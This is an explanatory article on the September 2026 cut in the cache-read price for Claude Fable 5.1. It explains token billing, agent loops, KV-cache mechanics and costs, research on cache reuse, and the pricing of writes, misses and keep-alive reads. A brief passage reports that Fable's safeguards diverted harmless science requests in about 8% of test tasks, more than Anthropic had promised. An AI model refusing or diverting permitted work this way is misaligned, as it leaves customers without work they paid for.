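# Claude Fable 5.1's cache-read price cut of September 2026

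## What Anthropic changed, and how the use of a model is billed

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, released Claude Fable 5.1 and cut the price of cache reads from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. A cache read is the reuse of text that the model has already processed and stored. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read and write text and in which Anthropic bills for it. According to Anthropic's announcement, the two prices that people usually quote, $10 per million tokens for text going into the model and $50 for text coming out, stayed the same as for its predecessor, Fable 5.

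Those two headline rates were the same for the old model and the new one, but Anthropic estimated that the typical customer would pay about a quarter less. Understanding that estimate requires knowing what goes into a bill, especially how much old text a model has to process again while it works.

### Tokens, turns and the cache

The cut applies to metered use, where customers pay by the token rather than through a flat monthly subscription. Most metered use goes through the API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token of English text at about four characters, or three quarters of a word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words.

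Input is everything in a request, such as the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. Output is everything the model generates in reply, including the reasoning it produces before its answer. The customer pays for that reasoning even when the software never displays it. Output tokens are the most expensive kind, at five times the price of input tokens on every Fable model so far.

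For a single question with a single answer, there is not much more to know. Agents are different. An agent is a model that works in a loop: it replies to a request by calling for a tool (open this file, run that command), the surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then calls for another tool or finishes. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the rival company's coding agent, describes the same cycle, which ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user. One request and one reply within the loop make a turn. (OpenAI uses the word more broadly, for the whole run from the user's message to the final answer.)

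The model keeps no memory between requests, so at every turn the software resends the entire conversation, with the latest reply and tool result added at the end.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The first request holds 20,000 tokens, made up of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the project and the developer's one- or two-sentence message. The model replies with 500 tokens of reasoning and a call to open a file. The second request repeats the first request and the reply, then adds the 4,500-token file, for a total of 25,000 tokens. The model then runs the test, and the test report adds another 1,500 tokens. On the third turn it rewrites the faulty function and runs the test again, and on the fourth it tells the developer that the test passes. These token counts are invented, but coding agents typically work in this pattern.

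| Turn | Prompt sent | Read from the cache | Written to the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 25,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 29,000 | 27,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Total | 101,000 | 72,000 | 29,000 | 2,500 |

The agent sent 101,000 tokens of prompt, of which only 29,000 were new. Without caching, the model would process all 101,000 from scratch, and the developer would pay the base input price of $10 per million tokens for all of them.

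Prompt caching avoids most of that work. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when a request comes in, the system checks whether it already holds the opening stretch of the prompt in processed form. If so, it uses the stored version; otherwise, it processes the whole prompt and stores it for next time. Processing and storing text for the first time is called a cache write and costs somewhat more than the base input price. Using the stored text in a later request is called a cache read, or cache hit, and costs far less. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses prompt caching automatically. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the customer pays the cached rate for the old part of the conversation, and the model fully processes only what has changed.

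The agent's output also becomes input on later turns. The developer pays the output price once for the 500 tokens that the model generated on the first turn. On the second turn those tokens are part of the prompt, so the developer pays for them as a cache write, and from the third turn onwards as a cache read. Tool results are billed the same way, except that they start as input, so the developer never pays the output price for them.

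A four-turn job is very short, and cache reads add up quickly in longer ones. Each request repeats all the earlier ones, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total text sent. InfoQ (2026), reporting on OpenAI's agent, describes this quadratic growth as a major design challenge and caching as the key to handling it.

Anthropic estimates that a research paper in a 500-kilobyte PDF comes to about 125,000 tokens. An agent that fetches such a paper early in a job normally has it in the prompt at every later turn. Each re-reading cost 12.5 cents with Fable 5 and about 3 cents with Fable 5.1, which over fifty turns comes to $6.25 and $1.56 respectively.

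Anthropic's pricing page gives an example bill for an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model. The session uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 70.5 cents, including 8 cents for running the session on Anthropic's servers. If 40,000 of the input tokens are cache reads, the total drops to 52.5 cents. The output costs 37.5 cents either way, more than half of the bill. The example is not very representative. It leaves out the charge for writing those 40,000 tokens to the cache, and 40,000 tokens is very little for an agent to re-read in an hour, since the four-turn repair above re-reads 72,000.

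These are list prices, the published rates before any discount. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts with large customers case by case, so they may pay less.

### Effort levels

A bill depends on the number of tokens as well as their price, and the customer can influence that number by setting the effort level. Claude Fable 5.1 had five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. At a higher level the model generally reasons for longer before it answers or acts, and so generates more output. Anthropic's developer guide, *Effort*, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort the model can still reason at length about a hard problem, though less than it would at high effort.

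The effort level applies to everything the model generates, including reasoning and tool calls. At lower levels, the model makes fewer and terser tool calls. Fewer calls usually mean fewer turns, and the model rereads the conversation on each turn, so a customer who lowers an agent's effort level will tend to save on cache reads as well as on output.

Anthropic suggests low effort for simple jobs where speed and cost matter most, and xhigh effort for coding and agentic tasks that run for over half an hour and use millions of tokens. The max level puts no constraint on token use. The default for Fable 5.1 was high on the API and in Claude Code, but medium in the Claude chat app and in Claude Cowork. Two people could therefore be running the model at different effort levels without either having changed the setting.

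Cost comparisons between models depend heavily on effort level, so a claim that one model is cheaper than another for a given job means little unless it includes the effort level used for each.

### Fable, Mythos and Opus

Fable is the top line of models that Anthropic sells to the general public. Mythos is the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it to organisations it has vetted, mostly in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable's safeguards divert many questions about hacking or biology to a less capable model, while Mythos answers more of them itself. Anthropic's rate card of September 2026 listed both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at $10, $50 and $0.25 for cache reads.

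Opus is the cheaper line below them. It was Anthropic's flagship before Fable arrived, and it is also where many of Fable's diverted requests end up. Anthropic now recommends it over Fable for most everyday coding and office work. (There are two smaller lines as well, Sonnet and Haiku.)

In April 2026, Anthropic released the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and operators of critical software. On 9 June, it launched Fable 5, the first model of that class available to the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, *Fortune*). At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which Anthropic presented as less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

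That was true, but hardly anyone had been able to buy Mythos Preview. For most customers the natural comparison was with Opus 4.8, the best Claude model they could use until then. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, which was $5 for input and $25 for output. Cache reads also cost twice as much, at $1.00 for Fable 5 and $0.50 for Opus 4.8, according to the launch price list in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

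People disagreed from the start about whether the new model was worth twice the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* used figures from Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models and combines ten evaluations into one index. Running the index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8 at its max setting, and Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. That percentage is a poor measure of value, since a model with a slightly higher average can finish a hard job that the other model fails. Still, customers with routine work had little reason to pay the premium.

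The safeguards added to the irritation. Anthropic had said they would divert requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Artificial Analysis saw this happen in about 8% of its test tasks, mainly on science questions. According to The Decoder, customers still paid for the diverted requests.

Anthropic then gave customers another reason to hesitate over Fable 5 by releasing Opus 5 during the summer, again at $5 and $25. That was half the price of Fable 5, the most expensive Claude model on general sale in late August. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

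In its announcement of 1 September, Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback about price, data storage, and safeguards that blocked harmless requests. To address price, it cut the charge for cache reads wherever it billed by the token. The company estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost about 25% less to run than Fable 5 for typical workloads, and that the saving could reach about 45% for complex coding and highly agentic work.

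Both estimates came from four weeks of actual use at default effort in August 2026. "Typical" covered use of Fable across the API, Claude Code and the company's enterprise product. "Highly agentic" meant work with long conversations and many tool calls, in which cache reads made up most of the cost.

Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, suggested that a more intelligent model was no longer enough for a successful release, and that companies now also had to deal with their customers' concerns. It described the price change as a cut in costs "for some users".

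Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 at the top of its line with Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). This time the company lowered the headline prices as well, to $8 for input and $40 for output, and it cut the price of cache reads to $0.20, still one fortieth of the input price.

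## Why reusing processed text costs less than processing it again

Cached text is billed at only one fortieth of the input price, even though the model still uses it on every turn. The provider can charge so little because most of the work of processing a prompt is a calculation that gives the same result each time, so the provider can do it once and keep the result. Reuse still costs the provider something, because it has to store a result that takes up far more space than the original text and move it back to a processor for each request.

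### Prefill and decode

Most of today's language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers, often several dozen. Inside the network each token is a long list of numbers (a vector), and each layer updates that vector using the text before it. The method for doing this is attention. At every layer the model computes three further vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the update. In symbols:

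$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. The product of Q and K gives the strength of each match, and the softmax function turns those strengths into weights that add up to one.

When a prompt arrives, the model computes the keys and values for all of its tokens in parallel, layer by layer. This phase is prefill, and it is heavy on arithmetic: roughly two operations for every parameter in the model, for every token in the prompt. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and large models have hundreds of billions of them.)

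In the next stage, decode, the model generates its reply one token at a time. Each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. To avoid recomputing them each time, the server keeps them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, in the memory of the GPU, the processor that runs the model. The model then computes vectors only for the newest token, though it still has to read the whole cache each time. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that this makes memory speed the bottleneck in decode, because the GPU does so little arithmetic for each byte it reads.

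A server therefore builds a KV cache for every request anyway. Prompt caching keeps that cache after the reply is finished instead of throwing it away. According to OpenAI's documentation, its prompt cache stores these key and value vectors, not the tokens themselves.

### Why the beginning has to be identical

At the first layer, the key and value for the word "bank" depend only on the word and its position. From the second layer on, they also depend on earlier words, so they differ between a prompt about rivers and one about mortgages. Later words don't affect them, because each word attends only to itself and the words before it.

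An agent can therefore add text to the end of a conversation without invalidating the cache. But if its software changes one word near the start, everything after that word needs prefill again, even if that text is unchanged. In the failing-test job described earlier, a timestamp in the first line of the instructions, updated each turn, would have prevented nearly all of the 72,000 tokens of cache reads.

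Servers find previously processed text in different ways. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, splits prompts into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) for each block, while SGLang, another engine, arranges prefixes in a tree, according to *Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving* (2026). Each vLLM hash also covers all the text before its block, so the same paragraph doesn't match if the text before it is different.

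Some agent software replaces early events in its history with a summary to keep the prompt short, but this can reduce how much of the prompt the server finds in its cache. When *EfficientAgent* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents, the share of prompt tokens found in the cache fell from 96.5% to between 51% and 61%. The server has to process the remaining tokens in full, so a shorter prompt can take more work than a longer one.

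Researchers have looked for ways to reuse stored results when the entire prefix doesn't match. Prompt Cache, a system from 2024, reuses attention results module by module. *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) describes a method that reuses stored chunks from elsewhere in a prompt and recomputes the vectors at selected positions. Both speed and accuracy depend on how much the server recomputes. OpenAI's service still requires the entire prefix to match.

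The server computes the keys and values for the model's replies during decode, so in principle the next request could reuse them. But Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found in *TraceLab* that Claude mostly processes its last reply again as new input. They suspect this is because prefill and decode run on separate machines and only the prefill machines write to the shared store. That would explain why the agent's reply in the failing-test job counts as a cache write on the following turn.

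### How much space the vectors take

Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, and each of these parallel runs is a head. The space that one token needs in the cache is:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The factor of 2 is there because each head stores a key and a value, and the head dimension is the length of each vector. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model that Shao and colleagues used in some of their tests, has 64 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, a token of roughly four characters takes up 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about a quarter of a megabyte.

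Bigger models generally need more memory to store each processed token. Zhao and colleagues give 327,680 bytes per token for Qwen-2.5 72B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B comes to the same figure. At that rate, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 GB, while its text would fit into 0.4 MB. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, and the model's own parameters take up most of it.

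Those figures already include the reduction in memory from grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share a single key-value head. The Chinese company DeepSeek reduced storage further with multi-head latent attention. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the model multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix to get a much shorter one. It stores only this short vector, from which it can rebuild the full keys and values, and a small extra key that carries the token's position. This comes to 576 numbers per layer for each token, compared with 2,048 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

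DeepSeek's next step was to merge the entries of neighbouring tokens. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) do this four tokens at a time in some layers and 128 at a time in others. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2 and 27% of the computation for each generated token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, describes a model that also shares entries between layers and stores most of them in about four bits per number. The main part of its cache is down to 890 bytes per token. (The model keeps separate entries for the latest 128 tokens, but that part doesn't grow with the conversation.)

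| Model | Bytes per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516,096 | 52 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 327,680 | 33 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 262,144 | 26 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 | 7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (main part) | 890 | 0.09 GB |

The largest of these caches is almost 600 times the size of the smallest. Storage space and loading time grow in proportion to cache size, so the cost of reusing text depends heavily on the model's design.

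### What a cache read still costs the provider

*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) contains a simple formula for the cost of keeping one piece of text and using it N times:

$$\text{total} = C_{\text{prefill}} + \sigma s T + N\,(C_{\text{load}} + \beta s)$$

The first term is the one-off cost of prefill. The second is the cost of storage, where s is the size of the cache in bytes, σ is the price of storing a byte for one unit of time, and T is the length of time. The last term is the cost of loading the cache and transferring its bytes (at β per byte), which the provider pays at every use. Without a cache, the total would be N times the cost of prefill.

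An agent that takes fifty turns over the same document spreads the cost of processing and storing the text over fifty uses, while the cost of loading it stays the same for each use. *Towards More Economical Context-Augmented LLM Generation by Reusing Stored KV Cache* (2025) reports that storage is usually a very small part of the total cost.

*Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) has figures for comparing loading with prefill, using Llama 3.1 405B on an H100. The model needs about 810 billion operations per token, and the GPU can do at most about 2,000 trillion per second, so processing a token from scratch takes at least 405 microseconds. The link from the server's main memory to the GPU carries up to 64 GB per second. At that speed, the token's 516,096 bytes arrive in about 8 microseconds, a fiftieth of the time. In the paper's own measurements,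 the link managed only 15 GB per second, which raises the fraction to about a twelfth. (A model of this size needs several GPUs, but adding GPUs usually adds links as well as computing power.)

Fable 5.1's price ratio of one fortieth falls between those two fractions, so a very low cache-read price is technically plausible. This comparison isn't enough to work out a profit margin, because Anthropic has published neither Claude's architecture nor what it costs to serve, and Claude's cache could be far smaller or larger per token than Llama's. Time on a data link also isn't worth the same as time on a GPU, which can sometimes work on other requests while the data is in transit.

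Loading processed text from a cache can even be slower than recomputing it. If a server processes R tokens per second and each takes s bytes in the cache, loading is faster only when the storage delivers more than s × R bytes per second. Apart from some fixed overhead, the length of the prompt doesn't affect the comparison. *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (2026) applies this to GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, which needs 48.4 KB per token and ran at 52,200 tokens per second on a machine with recent NVIDIA GPUs. The break-even speed is therefore about 2.5 GB per second. Network storage delivered at most 1.71 GB per second, so every load from it took longer than recomputing. A provider with busy GPUs may still prefer to load, because that leaves the GPUs free for other prompts.

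#### Where the vectors wait

GPU memory is the fastest place to keep a cache, but little of it is free. Reading 50 GB takes about 15 milliseconds from GPU memory and 800 milliseconds from main memory. Solid-state drives (SSDs) are slower than both, but larger and cheaper. Serving systems combine these tiers. According to vLLM (2026), its engine copies vectors from the GPU to main memory first and from there to disk, object storage or other machines. The vectors also return to the GPU through main memory.

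Providers differ in how long they keep the data. For the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through Azure, the system typically clears the in-memory cache after 5 to 10 minutes without use. An extended option described in Microsoft's *prompt caching* moves the vectors to storage attached to the GPU machines and keeps them for up to 24 hours. DeepSeek keeps the main part of V4.1-Flash's cache for at least 72 hours, which is much more practical when each token takes 890 bytes. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company holds the vectors in memory for the lifetime of the cache entry and then promptly deletes them, with an exception for certain models.

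Keeping cache entries longer lets more returning users reuse them, but the provider also has to store a lot of text that nobody is using. Zhu and colleagues estimated this trade-off from the pauses in their developers' sessions. If a server deleted entries after one minute, 85.4% of the input would come from the cache, compared with about 94% after five minutes and 98.6% after an hour. Going from five minutes to an hour takes about 2.7 times as much storage for idle conversations and gains only four or five percentage points.

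Cache space matters in busy systems even when the pauses are short. Shao and colleagues recorded coding agents working on real software issues, then replayed the same 4,427 model calls on eight GPUs, with up to 16 agents running at once. They changed only the amount of main memory available for the cache. With 5 GiB (about 5.4 GB) per GPU, the job took 209 minutes, barely less than the 212 minutes it took with no main-memory cache. With 20 GiB, it took 128 minutes, and the GPUs processed 93% fewer prompt tokens than with 5 GiB.

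Loading a token was more than six times faster than recomputing it on these machines, so the smaller cache was limited by lost data rather than slow loading. While one agent waited for a tool, the server handled the other fifteen, and data from their conversations displaced the first agent's vectors. With 5 GiB, 79% of the data the server wrote to main memory was gone before the agent's next call. The type of GPU also mattered. On the H800, which has about seven times as much computing power for each byte its link can carry, using main memory made every run slower.

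#### Reading the cache during decode

Prompt caching doesn't reduce the work of generating a reply. For each new token, the model has to use the earlier keys and values, whether they came from storage or from fresh prefill, so longer conversations tend to slow it down. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, Codex's median decode speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of input to about 55 with 185,000. Claude's overall speed, which includes the wait before the first token, stayed between 50 and 54 tokens per second over most of the range and dropped to about 43 with around 740,000 tokens of input. Speeds varied a lot at every length, so context length is only part of the explanation.

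Agents limit this cost by writing little per turn. The median step in those logs had about 119,000 tokens of cached input, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output. Newer designs also reduce the computation per output token by attending only to the most relevant entries. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context raises that computation by only a quarter. A provider can recover the remaining cost through the output price, so the cache-read price doesn't have to cover it alone.

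### Savings that researchers have measured

Servers have shared stored prefixes between requests for several years. PagedAttention, the 2023 method behind vLLM, divides the GPU memory for the cache into small pages that needn't be next to each other, so requests with the same beginning can share them.

*Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the system behind Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The system pools underused main memory and SSDs across a GPU cluster into one large cache. It let Kimi handle 75% more requests under real workloads, though other parts of the design, such as separate machines for prefill and decode, contributed to that gain. In the most favorable simulation, throughput rose by 525%.

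Ordinary chats repeat a lot of text. In ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, recomputing earlier turns can take up to 99% of the time spent processing input, according to *SARP* (2026). Agent prompts repeat text even more consistently. In the runs Shao and colleagues recorded, 98.1% of prompt tokens had already appeared in the same task's previous call, and prefix caching alone made coding agents up to 11.1 times faster. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache in everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. Most cache misses followed pauses while the developer was reading, thinking or typing.

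For *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers ran more than 500 sessions of web-research agents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions. Caching cut customers' API bills by 41% to 80% and the time to the first token by 13% to 31%. The lower bills depend on the discounts that the providers chose to offer, so they are poor evidence about the providers' own costs. The shorter wait comes from work that the servers skipped, but that wait also includes network and other delays that caching can't shorten.

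Reusing processed text leaves so little to compute that the bottleneck can move from the GPU to the storage network. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project involving DeepSeek and two Chinese universities, examined coding tasks that averaged 157 turns. The average context was 32,700 tokens long, of which only 429 were new, so 98.7% could come from the cache. GPUs sat idle waiting for the cached data because the network cards connecting the prefill machines to storage were saturated, while those on the decode machines had spare capacity. Routing some of the data through the decode machines multiplied throughput by up to 1.87 in offline work and by an average of 1.96 in live serving.

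Newer hardware makes this problem worse. Wu and colleagues calculate that data-transfer capacity relative to computing power fell by a factor of 14.4 from NVIDIA's Ampere generation of GPUs to its Blackwell generation. Recomputing text is therefore getting faster compared with loading it, and a provider that wants to keep its cost advantage on cache reads needs smaller caches or faster links.

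## How cache writes, reads and misses are billed

Anthropic's price for a cache write depends on whether the cached data lasts five minutes or an hour.

| Price per million tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 (current) | Multiple of base input price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | $10.00 | $10.00 | $8.00 | 1 |
| Five-minute cache write | $12.50 | $12.50 | $10.00 | 1.25 |
| One-hour cache write | $20.00 | $20.00 | $16.00 | 2 |
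| Cache read | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.20 | 0.1 for Fable 5, 0.025 since |
| Output | $50.00 | $50.00 | $40.00 | 5 |

The prices for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card that took effect on 31 August. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* now labels Fable 5.1 a legacy model but still lists it at $10 and $50.

Each cache price is a fixed multiple of the base input price. The price cut that came with Fable 5.1 lowered only the multiplier for reads. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, cache writes cost the same as before. The rates don't rise with prompt length, up to the model's limit of a million tokens.

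Two other multipliers can apply on top. Customers who can wait for their results can submit requests in a batch, which halves every token price. Customers who want Anthropic to process their data only in the United States pay 1.1 times the normal price. With both, a cache read with Fable 5.1 cost

$$\$10 \times 0.025 \times 0.5 \times 1.1 = \$0.1375$$

per million tokens, compared with $0.55 for Fable 5. Both multipliers apply to writes as well as reads, so they don't affect the ratio between the two.

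Batch customers can't count on getting the cache-read price. The system may run their requests at the same time and in any order, so one request may start before another has stored the text they share. Anthropic recommends sending one request that stores the shared text for an hour, then submitting the rest after it finishes.

### When storing text pays for itself

Storing text costs more than processing it once, so caching saves money only if a later request reuses the text. Let w be the write multiplier, r the read multiplier and n the number of later requests that need the same text. With caching, the customer pays w + nr times the base input price. Without it, the customer pays for the text n + 1 times. Caching is cheaper when

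$$w + nr < n + 1, \quad\text{or}\quad n > \frac{w-1}{1-r}$$

A five-minute cache write broke even at 0.28 reads with Fable 5 and 0.26 with Fable 5.1. A one-hour write broke even at 1.11 and 1.03 reads, respectively. Since reads come in whole numbers, a five-minute write paid for itself after one read and a one-hour write after two, with either model. Anthropic gives the same break-even points for its models in general.

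A one-hour cache write almost broke even after a single read. With Fable 5.1, writing a million tokens to the cache for an hour and reading them once cost $20.25, compared with $20.00 for processing them twice without a cache.

The cut gave customers almost no new reason to turn caching on, because the old discount was already large enough to justify it. In the failing-test job described earlier, the prompt text would cost $1.01 without caching, compared with 43 cents with caching on Fable 5 and 38 cents with caching on Fable 5.1.

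### What a miss costs

A cache miss happens when a customer's software is set up to reuse stored text but the server has no copy it can use. The server then processes the text again. If caching is still on, it also stores the text again, and the customer pays the write price instead of the read price.

For a stored context of 200,000 tokens, a five-minute write cost $2.50 with both models. A read cost 20 cents with Fable 5 and 5 cents with Fable 5.1. A miss therefore used to cost 12.5 times as much as a hit, and after the cut it cost 50 times as much. (With one-hour writes, which cost $4.00 for the same text, the ratio went from 20 to 80.)

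The price cut hardly changed the extra cost of a miss in dollars, but it made misses matter more to the total. Customers with badly managed caches therefore saved a much smaller percentage. Suppose an agent takes fifty turns with about 200,000 tokens of stored context. Each miss adds $2.45 with Fable 5.1, up from $2.30 with Fable 5, only because hits became cheaper. If every turn hits the cache, using that context costs $10.00 with Fable 5 and $2.50 with Fable 5.1, a saving of 75%. If five turns miss, the totals are $21.50 and $14.75, and the saving drops to 31%.

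### Why misses happen

Cached text must match the new prompt from the beginning, so the earlier a change occurs, the less of the cache can be reused. Anthropic puts tool descriptions first, then the system prompt, then the conversation.

| Change between two requests | What the server has to process again |
|---|---|
| A different model | Everything |
| A tool's name, description or parameters | Everything |
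| Turning web search or citations on or off | Instructions and conversation |
| The setting for whether the model may use tools | Conversation |
| Adding or removing an image | Conversation |

Some changes are hard to spot. A few programming languages, such as Go and Swift, can write the fields of a tool call in a different order each time, which changes the text without changing its meaning. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* describes an API feature that compares a request with the previous one and reports the first difference. If it finds none and the server still read nothing from the cache, the stored text had probably expired or the prompt was too short to cache.

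The Fable models can only cache prompts of at least 512 tokens. The server processes shorter prompts at the base input price without caching them, and doesn't return an error. This rarely affects agents, whose instructions alone usually run to thousands of tokens, but a developer who sends many short requests may not get the savings they expect.

Software can also put its cache markers in the wrong place. The server stores a prompt only up to each marker. If the marked section ends with something that changes every time, such as the current time, the server stores a new version on each request and never finds the old one. The customer then pays 25% more than without caching. The server also searches only 20 positions back from each marker for stored text (a position is roughly one message or one group of tool results), so it can miss a valid entry after a turn that adds many separate items.

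Stored text becomes available only once the model starts its first reply, so if ten agents open the same document at the same moment, each may incur a charge for writing it to the cache. When Claude Code starts a group of agents with the same opening text, it delays all but the first by up to five seconds so that the others can read what the first one stored.

#### Switching models or effort levels

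Each model has its own cache, so moving a 200,000-token conversation from Fable 5.1 to the cheaper Opus 5 meant writing all of it to Opus 5's cache. That cost $1.25, the same as 25 cache reads of it on Fable 5.1. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for two or three simple turns can easily pay more than by staying on the original model.

Such a switch can happen when Fable's safeguards refuse a request and the customer's software retries it on an Opus model. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for this case, which bills the retry as if the conversation had been on the second model from the start. Anthropic's retry tools claim the refund automatically. Developers who write their own retry code have to send back a token (here a kind of voucher, not a unit of text) within five minutes.

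Changing the effort level also loses the cache on most models. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let API customers avoid this by adding the new level as a message at the end of the conversation, which leaves the earlier text unchanged. An agent can then use high effort for one difficult step and return to low effort without the customer paying for the whole conversation again. Claude Code gained support for this in a later version, but it still doesn't work through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms.

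#### Editing the conversation

Some developers edit earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it or to insert a reminder and remove it on the next turn. Each edit causes a cache miss from the edited point onward. Anthropic offers alternatives that only add text at the end, including reminders that the model stops seeing after one turn and messages that add a tool partway through the conversation.

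Fable 5.1 came with a rule that pushes developers towards these alternatives. When the model reasons, the API returns its reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer's software sends back with the next request. For API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, the API returns an error if the software has changed any instructions, tools or messages that came before one of these blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the rule is mainly meant to stop others from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, and that more frequent cache reuse is an additional benefit.

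An edit of this kind would have caused a cache miss anyway, so the rule's main effect on caching is that developers get an error instead of paying for the miss without noticing. They can ask the API to drop the affected thinking blocks instead of returning an error, but dropping a block also changes the prompt, so the server can't reuse the stored conversation from that block onwards. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic applies the rule to all API accounts.

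Replacing a long conversation with a summary also changes the prompt, and the price depends heavily on when the developer does it. Claude Code writes the summary by sending the whole conversation to the model one last time. For a 200,000-token conversation on Fable 5.1, the input alone cost 5 cents if the conversation was still in the cache and at least $2.00 if the cache had expired. Anthropic warns that summarising costs the most when a user resumes an old session, so it is cheaper to do it before a long break than after one.

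### How long stored text lasts

Expiry is probably the most common cause of misses in everyday coding, since Zhu and colleagues found that most misses followed pauses by the developer. By default the server keeps stored text for at least five minutes. Each read restarts the five minutes, and Anthropic charges only the normal read price. An agent that keeps working can therefore use the same stored text for hours after paying for a single five-minute write.

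The cache's lifetime is measured from the start of a request, not the end of the reply. If the model takes four minutes to reason and reply, the next request has to start within about a minute of the reply ending to use the cache. At high effort levels, a slow tool call after a long reply can let the cache expire.

*Keeping the Cache Warm Pays* (Khailo, 2026) tested how strictly providers apply these limits by sending long prompts, waiting, and sending them again. On Anthropic's API, every stored prompt was still available after 300 seconds and none was after 360, so customers can't rely on a grace period beyond the lifetime Anthropic promises.

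A customer who expects longer pauses can pay for a one-hour write, but has to choose it before the text is cached. If the software requests an hour when it reads text cached for five minutes, the text is kept for only another five minutes. Claude Code uses the five-minute lifetime by default for customers who pay by the token, but they can change it in the settings.

#### Keeping a cache alive through a pause

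The other option is to keep the text cached by reading it at regular intervals, even when there is no work to do. Anthropic's API accepts requests that generate no output, so the customer pays only for the read and a few extra tokens. Khailo recommends an interval of about four minutes for Anthropic's models. Developers often use 30 seconds, which costs about eight times as much without making the text any more likely to stay cached.

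Suppose a developer with a 200,000-token context comes back 59 minutes after the last request began. Periodic reads take 14 requests during the break, and the developer's own request is the fifteenth read. The totals below include the first write.

| Method | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute write, then a read every four minutes | $5.50 | $3.25 |
| One-hour write, then one read | $4.20 | $4.05 |
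| Five-minute write, then another write after the break | $5.00 | $5.00 |

Over the hour, periodic reads cost more than any other option with Fable 5, including letting the cache expire, but became the cheapest option with Fable 5.1. Every Fable 5.2 price is 20% lower than its Fable 5.1 equivalent, so the order of the options is the same today.

Khailo's formula shows how long a pause can be before periodic reads cost more than writing the text again. If τ is the interval between reads, the limit is

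$$I_{\max} = \tau\left(\frac{w}{r} - 1\right)$$

With a four-minute interval and the Fable 5 multipliers, this comes to 46 minutes. Khailo, writing in July before the cut, gives the same figure for Anthropic. The Fable 5.1 multipliers raise it to 196 minutes.

These calculations assume that the developer comes back. If not, the reads during the break are wasted, and for the 59-minute break they cost 70 cents with Fable 5.1. A return within the hour saved $2.45, so periodic reads were worth it if the chance of a return was above roughly 30%. With Fable 5, the reads cost $2.80 and could save at most $2.30, so they lost money even when the developer was certain to return.

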